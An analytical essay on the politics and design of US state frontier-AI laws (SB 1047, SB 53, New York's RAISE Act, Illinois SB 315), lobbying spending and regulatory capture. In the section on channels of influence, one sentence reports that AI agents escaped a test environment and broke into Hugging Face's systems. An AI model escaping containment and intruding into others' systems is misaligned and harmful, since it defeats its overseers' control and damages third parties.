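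Cost to industry, the better predictor here, is part of both the political economy and the policy design explanations. It gives companies a reason to fight a bill, but it also depends on how the drafter writes the bill.

Le and colleagues treat the pilot's small-sample results only as signs of plausibility. They attribute its one high-cost success, the EU's transparency duties for general-purpose AI, to a strong regional regulatory culture. They say their main benchmark has superseded the 48-decision test, and they do not present the pilot's results as findings of the new paper.

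The main benchmark scores forecasts by balanced accuracy, the average of a forecast's accuracy on adopted measures and its accuracy on failed ones. Guessing scores about 0.50. A forecast based on a measure's name and summary scores 0.80, while one based only on which jurisdiction considered the measure scores 0.86. Adding the events that preceded the measure to the name and summary raises the score to 0.89.

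These results are weak evidence that a measure's place and timing matter more than its text. As Le and colleagues warn, adopted and failed measures are unevenly spread across jurisdictions in this collection, so the jurisdiction alone partly predicts the outcome. The forecaster also saw only a summary of each measure, which would hide most drafting faults.

### The unmeasured variable

These studies have good data on sponsors, parties and topics because legislatures publish it. Nobody publishes a score for drafting quality, so researchers leave it out and can mistakenly attribute its effect to the variables they do include.

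Suppose that bipartisan sponsorship raises a bill's chance of passing by 10 percentage points and clear drafting raises it by 20. Suppose also that 80% of bipartisan bills are clearly drafted but only 30% of the others are. A study that records sponsorship and ignores drafting will find:

Apparent effect of sponsorship = 10 + 20 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 20 points

The study would estimate the effect of sponsorship at twice its true size and find no effect of drafting. But it would underestimate the effect of bipartisan support if the two parties could agree only by leaving the difficult clauses vague, because bipartisan bills would then be worse drafted than others.

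Missing data on lobbying distorts the results differently, because it hides part of the political explanation. If a company persuades a speaker to send a bill to an unfriendly committee, the study will record the committee but not the lobbying behind it. Together, these gaps make the visible parts of politics look more important than both drafting and private pressure.

Texas shows what the missing variables might explain. It enacted an AI law in 2025, although it is as firmly Republican as Florida. The law's design may be the reason. Its sponsor, Giovanni Capriglione, told Bloomberg Government that he thinks it works best to target specific uses of AI that nobody wants, rather than what AI could do in theory. But the reason may also be timing, because Texas acted before Trump's executive order of December 2025, when Republican legislators had less reason to fear the White House. A dataset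 that recorded only party and topic could not distinguish between these explanations.

### A study that would do better

A better study would cover only sessions that have ended, so that no bill is still pending. *How coalition size shapes bill cosponsorship in the U.S. Congress* (2026) does this for the 93rd to 118th Congresses (1973 to January 2025) and counts any bill that never reached a vote as not passed. A study of AI bills should also include only those that impose duties on companies, leaving out those that just create task forces.

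People who don't know the outcomes would then score each version of each bill. They should score stringency and clarity separately, since a strict bill can be clearer than a weak one. Software can do some of this work. Pham and colleagues map a bill's definitions as a network and search for loops, where definitions depend on each other. They found a loop among three definitions in the federal AI Civil Rights Act of 2024. Some loops are harmless and others create loopholes, so a lawyer would still have to read them.

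As early as 2018, *How Predictable is Your State?* combined the wording of state bills with facts about their sponsors and committees in a statistical model to predict which bills would reach the floor. But a bill's vocabulary is a better guide to its subject than to whether anyone could comply with it.

To study lobbying, researchers could record who took a position on each bill and when, and trace where the bill's text came from. Pham and colleagues compare bills with two model bills, one associated with the software company Workday and the other written by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law. A close match suggests whose draft the sponsor started from, but it doesn't show why the sponsor chose it.

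The same technique can find nearly identical bills in different states. Because their design is roughly constant, political differences probably explain why some pass and others fail. Comparing successive versions of one bill in the same legislature can help show the effect of design, because the politics may change little between versions. If a new version passes soon after the old one failed, the new wording may be the reason, unless the sponsor rewrote the bill because she had noticed votes shifting.

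The main obstacle is the small number of relevant bills. If good drafting raises the pass rate from 10% to 20%, a study needs about 200 well-drafted and 200 poorly drafted bills to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Collecting those 400 bills would take ten years if legislators introduce around 40 substantive AI bills a year, which is one reading of Ball's "few dozen".

Forecasts could provide some evidence sooner. Le and colleagues have recorded predictions for 68 pending measures and plan to check their accuracy after the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Researchers could do the same for the 2027 state sessions by making one set of forecasts from the politics alone and another that also uses scores for each bill's drafting, then testing whether the drafting scores make the forecasts more accurate.

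## Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois

Comparing two versions of a bill in the same legislature can show what drafting achieves, and California comes close to offering that comparison. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed on September 29, 2024, and SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year later. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, so we can also see what happened when legislators elsewhere asked developers for more.

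### Two bills by the same author

SB 1047 and SB 53 both aim to prevent catastrophes, such as attacks with biological weapons that an AI model helped to design, and both use a threshold of 10^26 training operations to identify frontier models. Nearly all their requirements for developers differ. The comparison below draws on the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) and the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025).

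| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage | Models above 10^26 operations that cost over $100 million to train, and some expensive modified versions | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; heaviest duties only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Before training | Cybersecurity, a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down | No specific duty |
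| Before release | Test for critical harm; no release if the risk is unreasonable | Publish a transparency report |
| Liability | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm; the state can sue for damages | Follow one's own published framework; fines only |
| Audits | Independent and annual, from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
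| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |
| Whistleblowers | All employees, contractors and some unpaid advisers | Employees who work on critical safety risks |
| Cloud providers | Identify customers who could train a covered model | No duty |
| Updating the compute threshold | An agency rewrites it every year | A department recommends changes to the legislature |

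The biggest change from SB 1047 to SB 53 is who sets the standard. Under SB 1047, a developer that fully followed its own safety protocol could still have broken the law if the protocol was poor, and a court could have compared the protocol with those of developers with similarly powerful models. Under SB 53, a large developer must write, publish and follow its own framework. The framework has to cover ten listed topics, including how the company protects unreleased models from theft, but a company can cover them all while making few commitments that it could later violate.

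SB 1047 and SB 53 differ in both the size of their fines and the violations they cover. For a model whose training compute cost $1 billion, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $100 million for a first violation, compared with $1 million under SB 53. But SB 1047's percentage-based fines applied only to violations that caused injury, theft or damage, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety, while SB 53 allows fines even for a missing document. SB 53 fines only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that hides an incident breaks the law without risking that fine.

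### The politics of 2024 and 2025

Both bills passed the California legislature by wide margins. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) records votes of 48–16 in the Assembly and 30–9 in the Senate for SB 1047. The San Francisco Public Press gives 57–7 and 29–8 for SB 53. Khan and colleagues identified committees as the main barrier for state AI bills, but here the legislature passed even the stricter bill, SB 1047. The outcomes differed because Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53.

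SB 53's history suggests that making a bill stricter loses it some votes. According to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), the Senate passed an early version 37–0 in May 2025. The Assembly then added the duties to publish frameworks and report incidents, and eight senators voted no when the bill came back.

Organized opposition shrank much more. The San Francisco Public Press reports that 165 companies and organizations registered against SB 1047, whereas the Senate's analysts listed eight opponents of SB 53. Their list is incomplete, because it omits the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group whose long objection is quoted in the same document. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* also describes a quieter campaign in 2025, when opponents complained about paperwork and trade secrets, mostly in Wiener's office, after loudly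 warning in 2024 that liability would stifle small companies.

The design explanation predicts this for a bill that drops liability and exempts small companies. According to the San Francisco Public Press, only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI met SB 53's thresholds, and they did not act together. Anthropic, which had stopped short of endorsing SB 1047, gave Wiener technical help and publicly supported SB 53. Google took no public position. Meta launched a super PAC, a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections, to resist regulation.

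OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant if they signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The enacted law grants a small part of this request, allowing developers to meet the duty to report incidents by following a federal standard that California has found equivalent or stricter.

Newsom also had an expert report to rely on in 2025. After the veto he convened a working group led by the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, the Berkeley dean Jennifer Tour Chayes and the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. In June 2025 it recommended that developers disclose their safety practices and test results and report serious incidents, that outsiders verify the disclosures, and that the law protect whistleblowers. Li had opposed SB 1047, yet Transformer points out that the recommendations mostly mirrored that bill, except that the group hardly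 discussed liability. The report offered advice on policy design and also made it politically safer for Newsom to sign a frontier bill, because he could say he was following advice he had commissioned. In July the US Senate voted down a moratorium on state AI laws, which removed the concern that Congress might immediately suspend a new California law.

### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe and wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted". His stated objections were to the bill's design:

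- It covered only the largest and most expensive models. This could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialized models became just as dangerous.
- It ignored whether anyone used a model in a high-risk setting, and applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system.
- It did not rest on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading, and any framework had to keep pace with the technology.

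Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who favored the bill, did not believe that Newsom vetoed it because it left out smaller models. He thought Newsom would obviously have been no more likely to sign a bill that covered them too. Weeks earlier, Newsom had worried about the bill's "chilling effect", which Mowshowitz understood as a concern for small developers, and broader coverage would have made that effect worse. Mowshowitz thought the veto was more likely due to concern about innovation and the industry, successful lobbying, and Newsom's presidential ambitions.

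Only two of those three reasons are about politics rather than the bill's design. A governor who vetoes a bill because he thinks it would slow research is objecting to what the bill requires. So even if the complaint about size was a pretext, the real objection could have been to another feature of the design.

The industry's complaint was nearly the opposite of Newsom's. In an August 2024 coalition letter, CCIA (2024) and its allies argued that the bill's impact went "far beyond 'Big Tech'" to independent labs and academics. Senator Scott Wiener complained in a statement that Newsom was faulting the bill both for doing too little and for doing too much.

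Newsom's later conduct mostly supports Zvi. Like SB 1047, SB 53 selects models by training compute, and it reserves the main duties for companies with large revenues. A startup that has raised billions and trained a dangerous model, but has few customers, would have faced every duty in SB 1047 and faces only the lighter ones in SB 53. SB 53 is no more targeted at high-risk uses than SB 1047 was, and its compute threshold is harder to update. If Newsom vetoed SB 1047 for the first two reasons he gave, he should have had trouble signing SB 53.

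Zvi had also feared that the veto would lead California to regulate particular uses of AI and leave developers alone. He was wrong about SB 53 because he took Newsom's stated preference more seriously than Newsom apparently did.

A more charitable reading is that singling out the biggest models does more harm when the rule is strict, because it may slow innovation more, and when the public thinks the state has made those models safe. A law that makes companies publish their plans slows innovation less and gives the public less reason to assume the models are safe. Newsom may also have changed his mind after the working group accepted thresholds on condition that the state could revise or replace them. Zvi names Dean Ball as someone who believed at least part of the message, and Newsom later convened experts and signed a frontier bill, as he had said he would.

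Records from before the veto would be better evidence of Newsom's motive than anything he did afterward. If his staff had asked Wiener to cover smaller models or high-risk uses, that would suggest his stated reason was sincere, while a request for less liability, or no request at all, would suggest it was a pretext. One critic quoted by Zvi points out that Newsom could have told Wiener at any time that the bill didn't go far enough. Another test would be how Newsom responded to a bill as strict as SB 1047 that selected models by risk instead of size, but no such bill has reached him.

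### What SB 53 lost on the way

SB 53 was stricter in July 2025 than when Newsom signed it. Most of the changes came in two rounds, on August 29 and September 5:

- CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows a clause, later deleted, that required annual independent audits from 2030.
- The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- The revenue threshold for a large developer rose from $100 million to $500 million.
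- Developers no longer had to report the theft of a model unless it led to death or injury.
- Contractors and most employees lost their whistleblower protection.

One change went the other way. The number of deaths or serious injuries that counts as a catastrophe fell from 100 to 50.

A drafting problem could explain some of these changes but not others. Legislators might reasonably have doubted that enough competent auditors existed, although the clause gave the profession more than four years to grow and the working group had called for outside verification. The change on theft is much harder to explain on technical grounds. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that a thief with full control of a model could train away its safeguards. A report is most useful before that happens, and a theft is easier to identify than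 most of the incidents the law covers. A $1 million fine is also no easier to administer than a $10 million one. The July version was also about disclosure, so the argument that small fines suit a disclosure law would not explain the reduction.

These changes look like concessions, though it isn't clear to whom. Wiener's communications director said the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics had taken part in the discussions. When the San Francisco Public Press asked who was behind particular edits, Wiener's office said it was unable to answer.

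Even the weakened bill was not certain to become law. After the August amendments, Ball, a prominent critic of SB 1047, told Transformer he was roughly 75% confident that Newsom would sign SB 53 by the end of September. Jim Steyer, the founder of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that supported the bill, thought the decision depended on Newsom's need for money from the technology industry.

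### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California's passed SB 53. The vote was 58–1 in the Senate and 119–22 in the Assembly, according to Longterm Wiki's *S6953B / A6453B*. The bill resembled SB 1047 more than SB 53. It prohibited large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*.

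California had already enacted a milder law when Governor Kathy Hochul had to decide on New York's bill. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* reports that Newsom had described his law as a blueprint for other states, and Hochul used it as one. According to MultiState, she reportedly threatened either to replace the bill's entire text with California's or to veto it. City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) and eWeek's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* describe the bargaining that followed.

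| | Legislature, June 2025 | Hochul's proposal | Agreement, December 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | No | No |
| Test for a large developer | Spending on training compute | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine (first, later) | $10 million, $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, $3 million |
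| New oversight office | No | No | Yes |

The sponsors also won some changes in wording. Developers must describe in detail how they will handle various risks, whereas California's law requires them to describe only how they "approach" those risks. Assembly Member Alex Bores, who was running for Congress at the time, told City & State New York that the result proved California's law was not the ceiling that some in the industry had claimed.

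eWeek reports that industry groups that had held fundraisers for Hochul pushed hard for her changes, which weakened the bill. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, also attributes the final terms to pressure from the technology industry. Neither account proves that the fundraisers changed her mind, because a governor who already disliked the bill would also have welcomed the groups' support.

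Her complaint that the bill was not specific enough is fair for the ban, since there is no accepted way to decide when a model's risk is unreasonable. It doesn't apply to the fines or the reporting deadline, which were specific. The new test for a large developer has the advantage that companies can use it in both states. But it is more lenient toward companies that spend heavily on training and earn little, which City & State New York says would include many in China.

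Accounts differ on whether New York's legislature also passed an audit requirement. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that it did, and that negotiators removed the requirement during months of talks heavily influenced by industry. An early draft on the New York State Senate website requires annual independent audits. However, City & State New York doesn't mention audits among the provisions the sponsors lost to Hochul, so legislators may have dropped them before the June vote.

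### Illinois and the return of audits

Illinois enacted an audit requirement in July 2026. SB 315 requires a developer with more than $500 million in revenue to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, and it lets the attorney general seek the same fines as in New York, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The House passed the bill unanimously and the Senate nearly unanimously, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

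California deleted a clause from SB 53 that would have had an auditor check whether a large developer had substantially complied with its own safety protocol and send the attorney general a summary. Illinois passed a similar requirement almost without dissent, under which an auditor checks whether a company has followed its own framework. The Illinois version is stricter in that it starts two years earlier than California's would have, so the wording seems unlikely to explain why only California's failed.

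A better explanation is that the opposition had split. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights describes a fierce technology lobby in Illinois that did not include Anthropic or OpenAI. That June, Anthropic's chief executive had called for mandatory third-party testing. Geography probably helped too. All five companies that SB 53 covered are in the San Francisco Bay Area, so Illinois legislators have less reason to worry about driving them away.

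The earlier laws may also have made the Illinois law easier to pass. A company that California already requires to publish and follow a framework can comply in Illinois mainly by paying someone to check that it does. Levi and colleagues call the state laws an emerging patchwork, while Crowell & Moring think the three together amount to a national framework. "National framework" seems the more accurate description of the basic duties, which would help explain why two of the companies were willing to stay out of the fight.

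Design still explains some of the difference between the Illinois act and SB 1047. SB 1047 would have required auditors to assess whether a developer had taken reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe, while the Illinois act requires them only to check compliance, the part of the job they can more plausibly do.

In September 2026, California passed two laws on AI auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405, which OpenAI and Anthropic both backed. The governor was the same as when SB 53 lost its audit clause, and the companies were still based in the state, so geography cannot explain the change. The companies' support is the obvious political explanation.

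But the bill's design had also changed. The public commission in that summer's version of SB 813 would set standards for auditors, which answers the objection that nobody knows who is qualified to audit. The Illinois act may have contributed to both changes. Large developers now expected audits in 2028 whatever California did, so they had their own reason to want agreed standards. If so, this is an example of policy feedback across state lines.

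### How much each explanation can claim

Comparing SB 1047 with SB 53 is a poor way to separate the effect of a bill's text from the effect of politics, because both changed between the two bills. California tried only two of the four possible combinations, with each text tested only under the politics of its time.

| | Politics of 2024 | Politics of 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text of SB 1047 | Vetoed | Not tried |
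| Text of SB 53 | Not tried | Signed |

The new design was enough by itself to secure Newsom's signature if he would have signed SB 53's text in 2024, and the new politics was enough if he would have signed SB 1047's text in 2025. Both or neither could be true.

Governor Newsom probably would not have signed SB 1047 in 2025. That summer, California rejected even an audit requirement that would not have taken effect until 2030. In New York, Governor Hochul would not accept a bill much like SB 1047, although it had passed with huge majorities. The milder design was therefore probably necessary.

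Whether it was sufficient is harder to say. Newsom signed more than a dozen AI bills in the month before the veto, and SB 53 requires the sort of published safety protocol he said he wanted. But in 2024 he had no expert report or major developer's endorsement to point to. Even after the report came out in 2025, Ball thought there was about a one in four chance that Newsom would not sign SB 53 by the end of September.

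Even if we knew how SB 53 would have fared in 2024 and SB 1047 in 2025, we still couldn't settle how much credit to give the new text and how much to give the change in politics. Suppose the chance of a signature was 20% for SB 1047 in 2024 and 90% for SB 53 in 2025, and that it would have been 50% for SB 53 in 2024 and 40% for SB 1047 in 2025. Starting from SB 1047 in 2024, changing the text first adds 30 percentage points, and then changing the politics adds 40. If we change the politics first, that adds 20 points, and then changing the text adds 50. The new text therefore accounts for either 30 or 50 of the 70 points, and we have no evidence for preferring either order. The order matters because each change adds more once the other has happened, as it would if a mild bill and a favorable political climate reinforced each other.

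Policy design better explains why SB 1047 was vetoed and SB 53 was signed, since the stricter text would probably have failed in either year. But politics better explains the content of the laws, including why fines fell and theft reporting was left out, although neither provision was hard to draft. It also explains why Illinois could enact an audit requirement much like the one California had dropped ten months earlier. The evidence for the political explanation is somewhat stronger because the two audit clauses are more alike than SB 1047 and SB 53 are, but it still rests on a comparison between two states with different governors.

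## Lobbying and regulatory capture

Wiener's office could not say who asked for the changes that weakened SB 53, and such gaps are common in lobbying. We can usually see that a company wanted something and that a legislature later did it, but not whether one caused the other. Public records cover companies' spending fairly well and their access to officials partly. The political explanation depends on whether lobbying changes what those officials decide, which nobody has to report.

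### What companies spend

Companies that lobby the US federal government must report their spending every quarter.

| Company | 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | $26.3 million | $7.1 million |
| Alphabet (Google) | $13.1 million or $16.6 million | $4.1 million |
| Nvidia | about $5 million or $6 million | $1.3 million |
| Anthropic | less than $3.6 million | $1.6 million |
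| OpenAI | just under $3 million | $1.0 million |

The campaign group Issue One compiled the 2026 figures from the filings, and Tech Oversight, an advocacy group, published them. For 2025, published totals differ for Alphabet and Nvidia. Alphabet's lower figure comes from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, which cites Bloomberg, and its higher one from Raw Story, which cites Issue One. Nvidia's lower figure comes from Particle.news' *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025*, which is also the source of the OpenAI total, and its higher one from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Anthropic's figure for 2025 is an upper limit, since Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that the company spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. The article puts its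 spending in the second quarter of 2026 at nearly $2 million.

The companies that mainly build or supply AI still spend much less on lobbying than Meta, but their budgets are growing quickly. In the third quarter of 2026, Nvidia reported $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, each a record for the company. These figures total $5.79 million, but the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, put the total at $7.5 million. Infobae attributes the gap to accounting methods, since Nvidia uses a tax-law definition of lobbying and the other two use the one in the lobbying statute. That difference makes the companies hard to compare, but it doesn't really explain why the two totals for the same filings differ.

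A company reports one sum for all its lobbying, so nobody can tell how much of Meta's $26.3 million concerned AI. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) notes that the largest companies also lobby on privacy, online safety, trade and digital taxes. Even a company that sells only AI lobbies on many subjects. Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter lists 14 bills, including some on chip exports, children's safety, military AI and jobs, but doesn't give the company's position on any of them.

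Anthropic, the second-largest spender of the three that quarter, had publicly supported SB 53 and called for mandatory testing. Yet people often add up the sums as if all the money opposed regulation. Infobae, for example, quotes Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, as saying that all the money is on the side of no regulation and no accountability. Some lobbying also has little to do with regulation. In PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute says companies are also asking for industrial policy that supports them.

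The filings also don't itemize lobbying in state capitals, where all the American frontier laws have passed, or include campaign spending. Outside lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*, but their clients include companies that use AI but don't develop it.

### Whom companies meet

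Issue One counted 324 lobbyists working for Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI in the second quarter of 2026, or about three for every five members of Congress. The count indicates the companies' capacity to hold meetings. American filings don't show how many meetings took place, because they name the chambers and agencies a company contacted but don't list individual meetings.

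The European Commission discloses its senior officials' meetings with lobbyists. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) counted 97 such meetings on AI in 2023, of which 84 were with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society groups and one with academics. Google had ten. Members of the European Parliament registered 277 meetings on AI, and 67% of them (185) were with industry, up from 56% in 2019–2022.

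Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in November 2023 that industry accounted for 87% of the European Commission's meetings so far that year. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) cites a later figure of 77% for 2023. Industry had far more access than anyone else on either figure.

The effect of this access is less clear. Officials drafting rules for a new technology have good reasons to talk to the companies that build it, and those companies don't all want the same thing. Corporate Europe Observatory credits the lobbying with softening the AI Act's treatment of general-purpose models, but some members of Parliament already thought the stricter version would label harmless uses as high-risk.

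### Does the richer side win?

The best-known attempt to measure influence directly is *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner, Jeffrey Berry and colleagues. They asked a random selection of Washington lobbyists what they were working on, which gave them 98 issues from 1999 to 2002. They then interviewed 315 lobbyists and officials, identified the groups on each side and their resources, and followed the issues to see who got what they wanted.

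Policy stayed the same on about 60% of the issues. Differences in resources explained less than 5% of the variation in who succeeded (a correlation below about 0.22). If these numbers carry over to AI, having more money is a weak predictor of which side will win, and defending the status quo is a better one.

The correlation is weak partly because the two sides often had fairly similar amounts of money. Large companies and rich trade associations often opposed each other, and many had poorer groups as allies. Lobbyists may also spend most on the fights they expect to lose, which would make money look less useful than it is.

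The study also provides little evidence about power over the agenda. Suppose legislators think of 100 rules that would hurt an industry, but drop 80 because they expect the industry to defeat them. The industry fights the other 20 and defeats ten. A researcher who studies the fights will find that the industry wins half the time, although it has avoided 90 of the 100 rules. Baumgartner and colleagues' sample could not include rules dropped this way, because no lobbyist was working on them.

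Existing policy reflects earlier victories by powerful groups, so these groups can do well just by preventing change. The status quo then looks like an impersonal force, although part of its strength comes from the people who created it.

It is hard to prove that lobbying kept a rule off the agenda, because the rule may be missing only because nobody wanted it or knew how to write it. The best evidence would be drafts that a sponsor abandoned, along with the sponsor's reasons at the time. SB 53's deleted audit clause is this sort of case, but the reasons for deleting it are missing.

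For most of the past decade, the bias toward the status quo helped frontier developers in the United States because AI was unregulated. When companies tried to change the law by having Congress bar states from regulating AI, they failed, as Fakti.bg's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US* notes. This is consistent with Baumgartner and colleagues' results. Since California's law took effect, developers who dislike it have needed to win a vote to change it. A modest law may therefore help its supporters more than its provisions alone would, although Colorado's experience shows that an enacted law is not always safe.

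### Four channels of influence

Wei and colleagues studied how companies can influence policy without winning a vote, conducting 17 interviews with AI policy experts, including current and former congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks. Their definition of regulatory capture requires industry influence that harms the public interest, so a harmful policy that companies didn't influence isn't capture, and neither is a good policy they lobbied for.

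Agenda-setting, or steering officials toward some problems and solutions and away from others, came up in 15 of the interviews. In March 2025, OpenAI proposed that the US government give AI companies relief from regulation in return for their collaboration, according to Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026). The proposal presented state laws as a burden that could help China catch up, which turns a question about safety into one about national competition.

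Companies can also set the agenda by offering a solution first. Anthropic and others wrote voluntary safety frameworks from 2023 onward, and in 2025 California required large developers to publish and follow their own frameworks. The law could be a result of this agenda-setting, but legislators also had few other detailed designs to choose from, and a shortage of good designs gives more power to any group that has one ready.

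Advocacy, meaning direct contact with policymakers, came up in thirteen interviews. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That quarter OpenAI lobbied Congress, the White House and several agencies on subjects including cybersecurity evaluations of its most advanced models and frameworks for safety oversight. It also wanted antitrust protection for competitors who share information. Some of this lobbying may well be useful to the public, and officials could hardly write rules about the incident without hearing from OpenAI.

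Academic capture, in which companies influence researchers who then influence policymakers, came up in ten interviews. In March 2025 OpenAI launched NextGenAI, a consortium of 15 research institutions, with $50 million in grants, computing funds and access to its models. Academics who want to study large models often can't afford the computing themselves, so such support can affect which questions they ask without changing anyone's opinion. The program shows that universities depend on the company, but not that this dependence has changed any policy advice.

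Information management, in which a company withholds information from officials or selects what they learn, came up in nine interviews. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the document describing its safety tests only weeks later. *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge* (2025), in TIME, reports that British politicians considered this a breach of a commitment Google had made at an international summit. Google said the first release was experimental. SB 53 now requires a transparency report when a developer releases a new frontier model, so a law can be designed to prevent at least some information management.

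The interview counts measure what experts perceived in January and February 2024, before any American state had passed a frontier law. The participants included nobody who then worked for a company developing general-purpose models. The interviewer showed participants a list of mechanisms and asked which were most relevant, so a high count means many people recognized a mechanism and doesn't measure how many policies it changed.

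Most of the experts did not think US policy on general-purpose AI had been captured, though many worried about the industry's influence. They named 14 different goals for regulation, so they might also have struggled to agree on what counted as capture. One expert could approve of a policy because it helped innovation, while another could think the same policy failed to protect the public.

### What companies tell regulators in writing

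Federal agencies normally have to ask for public comments before issuing a rule. Some scholars fear "information capture", in which companies submit so much technical material that regulators come to depend on it. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues tested part of this idea in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (November 2026) by counting the evidence that commenters cite.

The study covered 40 federal proposals and requests for information on AI that had led to some government response, such as a report. These had drawn 13,698 comments, of which 2,664 remained after the researchers removed short comments, form letters and a few other kinds. A language model extracted the citations from the comments. In a sample that people had already labeled, it found 81% to 90% of them, depending on the type of citation. The researchers then used a regression to compare types of commenter, holding comment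 length constant.

Businesses cited less evidence than any other kind of organization. A business comment of typical length contained about four citations, while a university comment of the same length contained nearly ten. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Trade associations, which often represent the same businesses, cited legal sources at more than three times the businesses' rate, so companies may be leaving legal arguments to their associations.

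Businesses did not cite their own work unusually often, contrary to another of Tran and colleagues' expectations. Thirty-eight organizations of various kinds accounted for 55% of self-citations. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of it had not yet been peer-reviewed, compared with 38% for universities.

Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. This conclusion is reasonable for citations, but the companies' main advantage is what they know about their own unpublished models, which they can describe without citing anything. The study also has no data on whether regulators acted on the evidence, because many of the proposals have not produced a rule.

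Earlier research on other subjects is mixed on whether comments change final rules. Tran and colleagues cite work by Susan Webb Yackee and others finding that agencies respond to comments and that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. They also cite Alexander Love's analysis of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. An agency may discuss a company's comment at length mainly to protect itself in court.

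### Two opposite stories about capture

Some people who accuse AI companies of capture mean that the companies block or weaken rules. Others mean nearly the opposite, that the leading companies want rules because the burden will fall harder on their rivals, which is closer to Stigler's original theory. Dickinson (2026) takes the second view in *Law Proofing the Future*, arguing that laws written for a particular technology tend to entrench the largest companies, who help to write them, and that older general laws on matters like fraud and injury can handle most of what AI will do.

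In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting startups. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, replied a week later that California's SB 53, which the company had supported, exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. He said that harming startups would make no sense because they are among Anthropic's most important customers, and that the company would prefer a single federal standard.

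The reply is right about the main duties in SB 53. Suppose that meeting them costs a company $5 million a year. That is 1% of revenue for a company earning $500 million and 0.01% for one earning $50 billion, so the law favors the largest companies over one that has just crossed the threshold. But a startup earning $50 million wouldn't pay this cost. If it trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, it would have some lighter duties, but a company that can afford such a training run can probably afford to file a few reports. One expert told Wei and colleagues that regulation can hardly be what keeps newcomers out of a business where a single training run costs a billion dollars.

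The late amendments in California and New York also count against this account, because they changed the tests for who is a large developer in ways that let more of the leading companies' rivals escape the heavier duties. We don't know what Anthropic asked for in private, but the resulting laws are poorly suited to the purpose Sacks described.

Even with thresholds that exempt startups, regulation could favor some large companies over others. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that competitors have to spend money to reach the same level. Anthropic already had a published framework in 2025, and a rule that made xAI or Meta match it could help Anthropic without affecting startups. SB 53 would have only a weak effect of this kind because each company writes its own framework, while mandatory audits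 might have a stronger one.

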